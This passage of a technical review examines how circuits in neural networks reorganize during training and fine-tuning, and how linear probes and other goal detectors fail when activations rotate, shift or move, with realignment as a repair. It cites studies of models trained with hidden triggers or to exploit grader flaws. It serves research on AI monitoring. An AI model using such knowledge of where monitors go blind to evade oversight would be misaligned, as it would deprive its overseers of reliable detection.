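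The optimizers also differed. Truong used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient. When Sager and colleagues tried AdamW, the participation ratios based on neurons' activity and on deletion never settled. Over the last 30,000 epochs, they ranged from 0.02 to 0.77, while held-out accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

Much of this movement had little effect on the network's answers. Between 20 and 50 neurons had become active on every input, so they added a constant to all the scores and did not help choose among the answers. Fixing these neurons at their average activation changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Internal measurements can therefore change a lot while the network computes its answers in essentially the same way, and a researcher who relied on them alone could mistake these changes for a new circuit.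 Tracking spectra and participation ratios in the same runs would show how much of the change after generalization is of this kind.

### Clock and Pizza

The changes described so far affect how a network carries out one algorithm. Replacing that algorithm without changing the answers requires another that solves the same task. For modular addition, the best-known candidates are Clock, which adds the angles representing the two numbers, and Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the numbers' points on a circle.

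The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, so Pizza has to double the midpoint's angle, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains. Doubling requires only absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and neurons with ReLU can produce absolute values easily. Their scores for a candidate answer *c* are:

- **Clock:** cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- **Pizza:** |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

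Here *w* is 2π times the frequency, divided by the modulus. Take 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center. The right answer scores 1 with Clock but only 0.22 with Pizza. At frequency 2, the two numbers are close together and Pizza's score is 0.90. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with low scores at one frequency can get high scores at another. In the main example of Zhong and colleagues, accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

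The algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its design. The researchers varied how far the attention heads could adjust their weighting of the two inputs, from not at all to fully. Networks with little adjustable attention learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with more learned Clock. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and shifted in wider networks. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. After several attempts, the researchers got a very wide network with ordinary attention to learn Pizza, so design does not fully determine the algorithm.

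Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. They examined first-layer neurons that shared a frequency in a Clock and a Pizza network published by Zhong's team. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the number pairs filled a disc, as Pizza's midpoints do. The team also proved that if each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, and the waves for the two inputs follow the same statistical pattern, the neurons can form only a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), not Clock's circle. In 703 trained networks of each design, the waves followed the pattern the proof requires, so the team concludes that Clock as originally described doesn't arise naturally. The torus appeared in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding their embeddings. Since a disc is a flattened torus, the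 team counts both as one family.

McCracken and colleagues reach a similar view by examining single neurons. After they reordered the inputs according to each neuron's frequency, the neurons in a published Pizza network looked almost identical to those in networks with other designs.

Much of the disagreement is about which part of the network defines its algorithm. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its output scores, because many different circuits can produce the factor that depends on *a* − *b*. Their networks differ by that standard. When the researchers kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The two networks' first-layer activity is nearly the same, but both findings can be right because the output weights can turn similar activity into different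 scores. The case for a single algorithm is good at the level of the hidden neurons, but the networks still respond differently when part of them is deleted.

Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that such disputes may not always have one answer. In their tiny networks, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of the same network equally well. Claims that a circuit has moved have the same problem. Spectra, tensor similarity and participation ratios avoid it because they compute the same quantity at every checkpoint instead of searching for a new explanation each time. But they only show that something changed, and an explanation is still needed to work out what the network now does.

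### Whether one run has switched between complete algorithms

None of these studies shows a network switching from one complete addition algorithm to another within a single run while its accuracy stayed perfect. Zhong and colleagues found the transition between Pizza and Clock by comparing separately trained networks with different amounts of attention. The variety Truong found is also between runs. Among 32 networks trained on the same task, no two finished with a spectral similarity above 0.9, and the average similarity was about 0.2.

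In the nearest case, Zhong and colleagues plotted the scores of a Clock network at several points in training. Early on, the scores had a pattern like Pizza's, which gradually disappeared. This is a single run, and the pattern doesn't establish that an early Pizza could have solved the task by itself. If Moisescu-Pareja's team is right, the network didn't change algorithms either.

A Pizza network from the same study shows a smaller change. It had extra circles that helped with pairs lying nearly opposite each other on the main circles. At epoch 600, removing an extra circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the finished network, the extra circles were still visible in the embedding, but removing them lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points.

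Networks trained on other tasks only partly show a mechanism being replaced while behavior stays the same. Singh and colleagues' image-labeling networks changed strategy within one run, but the two strategies produce different answers when a prompt swaps the labels. Some of Chughtai and colleagues' small networks replaced one representation with another late in training, but both representations belong to the same general algorithm.

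A finished circuit may also be hard to replace. In another set of experiments, Truong took pairs of networks that had not yet generalized and split each network's weights into their total size and their direction (the proportions among the weights). Truong then combined one network's size with the other's direction and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final spectrum was closer to that of the network that supplied the direction. Random directions equally far from the original had no such effect.

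When Truong shifted the direction gradually from one network's to the other's, the final circuit switched from one to the other at a threshold instead of becoming a blend. On addition, the switch came when the direction had moved 24 to 30% of the way in networks with large weights, which were still far from generalizing, and 64 to 89% of the way in networks with small weights, which were close to generalizing. Truong had chosen pairs with very different weight sizes, so the result shows a difference between two groups but doesn't give a general formula. It suggests that a network's circuit becomes harder to change as its weights shrink. All the transplants took place before generalization, so it is unknown whether the circuit continues to become harder to change afterward.

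## Moving circuits in language models

Several studies have followed circuits through the training of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They show that attention heads and other components gain and lose roles, sometimes with little change in how well the model performs a task. None shows a language model switching from one complete algorithm to another while its behavior stays constant.

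### Heads that change roles during pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of pretraining in Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. The models studied had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

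The study used four simple tasks. In the one researchers understand best, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The others were choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a year so that it falls after one already mentioned, and matching a verb to its subject.

To find a circuit, the researchers wrote a second version of each prompt with a different right answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. For each connection between two components, they estimated how much the model's answer would change if only that connection carried its activation from the second prompt. The circuit was the smallest set of connections with large estimated effects that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from the second prompt.

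Some attention heads have recognizable roles that researchers can test for. Name-mover heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", which helps with the task involving years. The model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behavior toward the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Apart from small fluctuations, the model's performance on the tasks did not decline.

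Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At the end of training, the model finds the right name in three steps:

1. Some heads detect which name occurs twice.
2. Other heads use this information to direct attention to the name that occurs once.
3. Name-mover heads copy that name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

The researchers scored each step by disabling the heads with the relevant role and dividing the damage by the damage from disabling every head that could have done the step. For example, if disabling the heads in step 2 reduces the right name's lead by 3 points, and disabling all the heads that could have done their job reduces it by 5, the score for step 2 is 60%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not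 shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

This is the most direct evidence that a language model can keep an algorithm while changing the components that carry it out, but it has some gaps. A score of 60% means that heads outside the described roles produce much of the effect, so a second mechanism could grow or shrink there without being obvious. The researchers also calculated the scores only once every type of head had appeared in the circuit, which excludes any earlier algorithm that used other types. They examined only the name task in this detail and expect that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, may behave differently.

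The composition of the circuits also changed. Larger models tended to keep more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next, but the circuit for choosing pronouns changed significantly even late in training. Circuit sizes sometimes fluctuated considerably with no clear pattern. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components compensate when one stops working, may keep performance steady, but they did not test this.

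### Three heads and a shrinking circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B on bracket matching. The model reads a string of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] (, and has to close the bracket that was opened last. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP (a block of neurons that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components.

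The researchers measured the correct closing bracket's lead over a randomly chosen incorrect one, then set a single component's output to zero and measured the lead again. The table shows how much the lead fell when they did this to each of three heads in layer 7, on strings with two types of bracket. A negative number means the model did better without the head.

| Disabled head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
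|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| Head 5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| Head 2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

At step 1,000, only head 4 helped the model get the right answer. By step 3,000, head 4 was hurting and heads 5 and 2 were helping. At the end of training, only head 2 of the three still helped. A monitor fixed on head 4 at step 1,000 would have tracked a component that later pushed the model away from the right answer.

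The circuit as a whole became smaller. The researchers disabled the model's components, then restored them one at a time until they had recovered 80% of the intact model's lead. They needed 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end. One head in layer 14 was the eighteenth component they restored at step 1,000, the second at the three middle checkpoints and the fifth at the end.

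Pythia-1B's behavior also changed across these checkpoints, because it was still learning to match brackets. At the end, it gave the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time on strings with four bracket types. The 80% target therefore referred to a different level of performance at each checkpoint. The search also finds only one sufficient set of components, and as Méloux and colleagues showed in tiny networks, other sets may work equally well.

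The study comes closer to constant behavior with the eight heads of the first layer, on strings with four types of bracket. The right bracket's lead was 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at step 143,000. In between, the heads' contributions changed considerably:

| Effect on the right bracket's lead | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when all eight heads are disabled together | 2.80 | 1.56 |
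| Sum of the drops when each is disabled alone | 0.08 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the model could largely make up for the loss of any one head, but not of all eight. By the end of training, the effects of disabling each head separately added up to almost the effect of disabling all eight together. At the earlier checkpoint, a researcher who disabled one head at a time would have concluded that the first layer hardly mattered.

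Even here the model's accuracy fluctuated between the two checkpoints, so only the endpoints match. The size of the effect also depends on the method used to disable the heads. At the end of training, setting all eight outputs to zero reduced the lead by 1.78 on a separate set of strings, but replacing them with their average at each position reduced it by only 0.14. Most of the larger reduction therefore came from removing output that hardly depended on which brackets the string contained. Some of the change since step 32,000 may be in how much later layers rely on this background output, rather than in how the model matches brackets.

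Ji and colleagues also asked whether they could follow such changes without first working out the circuit. Singular learning theory describes a network by how much its loss rises when its weights change slightly. The more important a component is to the output, the more small changes to its weights should disturb the model's predictions. The researchers measured this sensitivity for every component at every checkpoint and compared it with the damage from disabling the component.

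A component's sensitivity and the damage from disabling it tended to change together between neighboring checkpoints, with a median correlation of 0.51. But sensitivity correlated almost as strongly (0.50) with the typical damage across all components, so it mostly picked up a trend in the whole model. Measuring how predictions respond to slightly scaling a component's output worked far better, with a correlation of 0.97, but that is close to a mild version of disabling the component. At the end of training, a related sensitivity measure ranked components much as disabling them did on artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural contexts. These measures can show that a model is reorganizing, but researchers still have to identify what each component does.

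### Grokking in language model pretraining

Grokking is difficult even to define for pretraining. A small network trains on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text about once, and its test questions differ considerably from its training data.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in 10 checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. The researchers took 10,000 pretraining texts and 10,000 test questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific domain. They counted a text as memorized once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned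 each checkpoint to follow instructions and then gave it the test questions.

OLMoE memorized different groups of texts at different times, and accuracy on related questions improved later. The delay was longer for groups it memorized late. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because the model did not begin to generalize on all groups at the same time.

They then recorded each text's route, the list of experts given the most weight in each layer. To compare two routes, they counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one into the other. If one text used experts 3, 7, 2 and 9 in successive layers and another used 3, 7, 5 and 9, the distance would be 1. Routes grew apart while the model was memorizing. Afterward they became more alike, even though the loss on the memorized texts was flat. Routes converged fastest in the early layers but became more varied in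 the last layer.

Test accuracy rose as the routes converged, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas. Training loss was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.79 where a negative correlation would be expected. Li and colleagues propose using the routes to monitor generalization during pretraining, since recording them takes almost no extra computation and requires no test questions.

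The changing routes are good evidence that a large model can process the same texts through different components while its loss on them stays flat. The evidence for grokking is weaker. With at most 10 checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily will be strongly correlated. The researchers also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, which partly produces the jump in accuracy within each group. They acknowledge that a model can reach a low loss on text it has not yet read by combining what it learned from other text, so a low loss does not have to mean memorization.

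A new route does not imply a new algorithm, because two experts may do much the same computation. The algorithm may also change without a new route, if an expert changes what it does while the router keeps choosing it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to intervene on the experts, for example by forcing a later checkpoint to use an earlier route.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the earlier study for testing the model only after fine-tuning, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. They also point out that the study had no validation set in the usual sense. As a substitute, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical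 sentence a higher probability. They searched the pretraining text for the short phrase containing the difference, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". Pairs whose phrase appeared there served as training examples, and the rest as held-out examples.

The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. They trained the 60-million-parameter model three times. For five grammatical rules, including subject-verb agreement and irregular past participles, its accuracy on unseen phrases took 100 to 900 steps longer to reach 80% than its accuracy on phrases it had seen. The delay was generally shorter when they divided the same pairs at random.

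Over the same period, a few attention heads began to attend more from the word that distinguishes the two sentences to the earlier word that determines its form, such as the subject of a verb. These heads differed from rule to rule. In other layers, attention to the earlier word stayed about the same or fell. The difference between the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also spread over more dimensions, so the model did not develop one simple grammar signal that a detector could track.

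This is delayed generalization, but the resemblance to grokking is limited. The model's overall training loss fell smoothly, so there was no long plateau after it had learned its training examples. Phrases that occur in the pretraining text are probably also more common and therefore easier, and randomly dividing the pairs does not control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also excluded a sixth rule, which passed their other filters, because it showed no delay. Doshi and colleagues isolated a memorizing circuit in a small network, but neither this study nor the one on OLMoE did so. The results therefore show when the model starts to apply a rule to new phrases, but not that a general mechanism replaced a memorizing one.

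### Circuit distance and stability during fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on smaller datasets to improve particular skills or behavior. Some try to limit side effects by finding the circuit for a task and training only that part. This assumes that the parts that matter before training will still matter afterward. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by tracking circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during 10 epochs of fine-tuning. They used 15 datasets and usually trained a model on a target task together with a second task it was supposed to retain.

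They introduced two measures, both based on how much the output changes when researchers replace the activation that a connection carries:

- **Circuit distance** is the sum, over all connections, of how much each connection's effect has changed since the start of fine-tuning. The researchers scale it to make tasks comparable.
- **Circuit stability** is the agreement between two circuits found at the same checkpoint from different random samples of the data, each containing 20% of the examples. It is a rank correlation, so it is 1 if both samples put the connections in the same order of importance.

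Chen and colleagues interpret a large distance with high stability as a sign that a well-learned mechanism has moved to new components. They found that attention usually changed more than the MLPs. The distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs on a pattern-copying task, and 1.15 for attention and 0.46 for MLPs on a set of factual claims.

Circuits also changed on tasks that Mistral-7B could already do. The researchers compared tasks with an initial accuracy above 70%, tasks below 40%, and sets of 500 examples that the model initially answered without error:

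| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Above 70% at the start* | | | |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | +3.4 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Positive or negative review | +22.5 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Resolving an ambiguous reference | +14.8 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| *100% at the start* | | | |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | −2.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Positive or negative review | −6.9 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
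| Resolving an ambiguous reference | −5.9 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| *Below 40% at the start* | | | |
| True-or-false logic | +39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Arithmetic | +32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Matching "themselves" to its subject | +29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 |

Attention changed more than the MLPs in seven of the nine cases, and both exceptions were on the pronoun task. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers count separate matrices for every attention head but only two for each MLP, so the totals cover very different numbers of connections.

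Attention still changed on tasks the model had largely mastered, but about 40% less than on the others (an average attention distance of 0.98 versus 1.64). The average was 0.97 for examples the researchers had chosen because the model already answered them correctly, so accuracy on these could only stay the same or fall. These examples come closest to a circuit moving while behavior stays constant, but the model got some of them wrong afterward.

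A large distance does not necessarily mean that the circuit has moved. Suppose a circuit has three connections with effects of 3, 1 and 0. If fine-tuning doubles them to 6, 2 and 0, the distance is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. If it instead shifts some of the first connection's effect to the third, giving 1, 1 and 2, the distance is also 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. Fine-tuning often makes a model more confident in answers it already gives, which could enlarge the effects without moving the circuit. Comparing how the connections rank by effect before and after training would separate the two cases, since doubling leaves the ranking unchanged. Circuit stability does not do this, because it compares two samples at the same checkpoint.

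The circuit measurements are also noisy. Before any fine-tuning, stability was 0.63 for pattern copying and 0.78 for questions about biology, so two samples of the same data can give noticeably different circuits even when the network's weights have not changed. The reported distance starts at 0 only because the initial circuit is compared with itself. A better baseline would be the distance between circuits from two samples at the same checkpoint, and only distances clearly above that would indicate a real change.

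The distance also varied across three discovery methods, from 1.27 to 1.55 on arithmetic and from 3.27 to 4.66 on pronouns. But in those runs the method determined which components the researchers trained, so the differences do not come from measurement alone.

Too little training data is a less likely explanation. Increasing the dataset for the name task from 500 to 100,000 examples hardly changed attention distance, which went from 1.57 to 1.50, but raised attention stability from 0.55 to 0.70. The distance did increase when the model had to retain more tasks at once, rising for pattern copying from 1.43 with no other task to 1.85 with ten.

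Behavior can also change drastically during fine-tuning. In one run on pattern copying alone, accuracy fell from 45% to zero within two epochs, stayed there for two more, and then recovered unevenly to 88%. Circuit distance peaked at 1.65 in the third epoch, when accuracy was zero and any ordinary test would have caught the failure.

The best evidence that the important components change comes from a different experiment, in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic. They trained either all the components, only the 800 most important ones in the initial circuit, or 800 chosen at random. Training either set of 800 worked better than training everything, but the initial circuit was not substantially better than the random set. When they instead used the circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning, accuracy improved on both the arithmetic and the task the model was meant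 to retain, so the later circuit contained useful information that the earlier one lacked.

They argue that an old circuit is a better guide for factual knowledge, because MLPs store much of it and change less. When they trained the model to forget biology facts, the initial circuit scored 73.6% on forgetting, compared with 71.6% for random components. For pattern copying, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small.

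None of these measurements shows what the changed connections compute. After fine-tuning, new attention heads might carry out the same steps as the old ones, as they did in Pythia's name task, or reach the same answers by different steps. To find out, researchers would need to run the role-by-role test of Tigges and colleagues before and after fine-tuning, on examples whose answers did not change.

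## How goal detectors fail when the mechanism changes, and how they are repaired

Role changes like those of the heads in Pythia matter for safety mainly because goal detectors rely on particular places or directions inside a network to tell what a model is doing. Each kind of detector relies on something different.

### What the detectors read

A probe reads one property from the activations at one layer. In a well-known case, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for models with a hidden trigger by taking the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting prompts and scoring new inputs along that direction. Tsatsos (2026) reports in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that such directions also worked on models with other hidden goals, as long as the models came from the same base model. A high score therefore suggests that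 a trained-in behavior is about to appear, but does not show which goal is behind it.

Other detectors monitor a particular component of the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to move an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. The cheese was always near the top-right corner during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

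About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 × 16 values each. The researchers found by inspection that the activity of 11 channels followed the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the agent's preferred move at a key junction 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze.

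Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for a goal they have not specified in advance. This separate network learns a large dictionary of features and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, including exploiting their flaws. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, and sparse autoencoder features were among the tools that helped.

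Some detectors track a trait during training. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or malice, and an automated procedure derives it from a written description. Personality changes caused by fine-tuning correlated strongly with how far the activations had moved along the corresponding vector.

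### A linear probe when the activations turn

A linear probe computes a score:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe reports the property when *s* is above a threshold, which is 0 in the examples below. Only the part of *h* that lies along *w* affects *s*, so the probe can't detect changes in *h* at right angles to *w*.

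Suppose that further training turns, stretches and shifts the activations, so that an input that used to produce *h* now produces *Ah* + *c*. *A* is a matrix and *c* a list of constants. The old probe now computes:

*w* · (*Ah* + *c*) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *h* + (*w* · *c* + *b*)

The probe now measures the original activations along *A*ᵀ*w* instead of *w*, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped, and all its scores are shifted by *w* · *c*.

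In two dimensions, let *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0. Before the change, the average activation is (2, 0) when the property is present and (−2, 0) when it is absent. A 60-degree turn moves (2, 0) to (1, 1.73), which lowers the probe's output from 2 to 1. A 90-degree turn moves (2, 0) to (0, 2), where the output is 0.

The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calculation assumes that individual activations scatter around each of the two averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

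| Turn | Average score, property present | Average score, property absent | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | −2 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0.993 |
| 60° | 1 | −1 | 0.921 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −1 | 1 | 0.079 |

The 60-degree turn halves the signal, but the AUROC is still above 0.9 because the two groups started far apart. After a 120-degree turn, the probe is wrong most of the time.

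If the activations instead keep their direction but shift by *c* = (3, 0), the average scores become 5 and 1. Both are above the threshold, so the probe now reports the property on most inputs that lack it. The AUROC is still 0.998 because inputs with the property score higher than inputs without it, so a study that reports only AUROC would miss this failure.

To correct the probe, we need new values *w*′ and *b*′ that give every input its old score. If *A* has an inverse, they are:

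*w*′ = (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*  and  *b*′ = *b* − *w*′ · *c*

Substituting these gives *w*′ · (*Ah* + *c*) + *b*′ = *w* · *h* + *b*, as required. After the 60-degree turn, *w*′ is (0.5, 0.87), and the point (1, 1.73) scores 2 again. After the shift, *b*′ is −3 and the average scores return to 2 and −2. If *A* has no inverse, it flattens the activations in at least one direction and destroys any information that lay only in that direction.

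In practice nobody knows *A* and *c*, but researchers can estimate a map from new activations to old ones by running the same prompts through both checkpoints. They then feed the mapped activations to the old probe. This method, called realignment, requires no labels. With 256 activations per position, the estimate needs at least 257 prompts, and more if the activations are noisy.

Realignment can make a probe report a property that the new model has lost, which is a particularly serious problem for goals. Suppose the old model pursued a goal on every prompt, so the probe always gave a score of 2, and further training then removed the goal, so the score is always 0. A map fitted to reproduce the old activations will add the missing 2 back as a constant, and the realigned probe will report the old goal on every prompt. More generally, the map learns to predict what the old model would have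 represented, as far as the new activations allow. Realignment is therefore safe only if there is independent evidence that the property has not changed.

### Encoded differently, moved or gone

A low reading can have three quite different causes, and each requires a different repair:

| What happened | Refitted probe at the same place | Search of the rest of the network | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
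| The network encodes the information differently | Works | Not needed | Realign the old probe or refit it |
| The information moved to other components | Fails | Finds the information elsewhere | Search again and attach the detector to the new place |
| The network no longer computes it, because another mechanism took over | Fails | Finds nothing | Build a new detector for the new mechanism |

When a function moves from one part of a network to another, a detector can fail depending on where it is attached. In Pythia, a head in layer 11 took over from a head in layer 5 as the main successor head. A monitor on the layer 5 head would have stopped working. A probe after layer 11 might have been unaffected, because it uses the sum of the layers' outputs up to that point, whichever head contributed the information. A probe after layer 7 would have missed the new head's output, which is added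 only at layer 11.

Information can also disappear while the model's performance stays the same. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small transformers on invented stories, with an extra objective that pulled their activations toward simplified reconstructions of those activations. The networks predicted text equally well, but probes could no longer read details of the story. Freshly trained probes failed too, so no realignment could have recovered the details.

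In another experiment, Dingeto gave Pythia-160M extra training that kept 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations, then continued training the model without it. For one group of these words, the AUROC of freshly fitted probes was 0.98 at first, 0.83 after 250 steps and 0.79 after 2,000, close to the 0.77 of a comparison model that never had the extra training. Replacing these activations had barely affected the model's behavior, so a lower AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model acts differently.

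Repairing the old detector, even perfectly, is the wrong goal when another mechanism has taken over. For example, once Singh and colleagues' image-labeling network had switched from lookup to stored knowledge, a detector for lookup had nothing to detect. A more serious problem is that the old information may still be readable after it has stopped determining the answer, as the correct sums were in Du and colleagues' addition network.

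Two mechanisms can also operate at the same time, so that an accurate detector for one misses the other. In the maze network, the 11 channels can correctly indicate where the cheese is while the agent walks to the top-right corner. The channels also don't account for all of the cheese-seeking. Mini and colleagues measured how readily the agent walked to each square of a maze after they edited the channels to target it. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, with average scores of 0.695 and 0.647. Moving the real cheese worked even better, which suggests that other cheese-seeking mechanisms remained unidentified. If further training had strengthened one of these other mechanisms, the 11 channels could have become inactive while the agent still pursued the cheese.

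### Probes that go stale

Dingeto reports the steepest decline. The small story networks had eight layers and 256 activations per position, and probes read details such as a character's name from layer 4. After 1,500 more training steps, the old probes performed close to chance in all three runs. Probes also failed in all six transfers between separately trained networks.

A map of the form *Ah* + *c*, fitted without labels to about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases, so the information had survived. These cases appear to be the three later checkpoints and the six pairs of separate networks. In the three cases that Dingeto analyzed further, a pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Maps that also stretched the activations and changed 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it. Real drift is thus more complicated than the rotation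 in the two-dimensional example, but a linear map can still undo it.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes a broader test on two chat models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan froze the probes, changed the models in 12 ways, and measured the AUROC again in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update, and training sample.

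The type of update made the largest difference. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. The property also mattered:

| What the probe detects | Typical AUROC before the update | Median change | Share falling by 0.05 or more |
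|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% |

These changes in AUROC understate the problem for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probes' detection rate for high-stakes situations fell by a median of 12 percentage points, although their median AUROC fell by only 0.014.

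In most cases the information was still in the activations. Refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment without labels met the study's standard in all of them. That standard was lenient, requiring only that a repair recover half of the lost AUROC or bring the AUROC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For private information, realignment brought the AUROC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the method depended on matching each new activation to its old counterpart.

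All four probes detect properties of the prompt, which stay the same when the model changes. For example, a private phone number in a prompt is still private after fine-tuning. Realignment worked on these probes, but this does not show that it would work on a probe that detects a goal, because training can remove the goal from the model.

### Probes that keep working

Tsatsos reached a more optimistic conclusion with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Tsatsos trained a probe to tell unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording, such as asking how to kill a person or how to kill a Python process. The probe then went unchanged to a successor that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from a stronger reasoning model. The table shows how far the direction separating the two kinds of request had turned, and the AUROC of the old and freshly trained probes:

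| Base model | Turn | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | Fresh probe, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

Turns of this size should leave 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, since the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82. The old probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was at right angles to their weights. Directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts. The angle by itself was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

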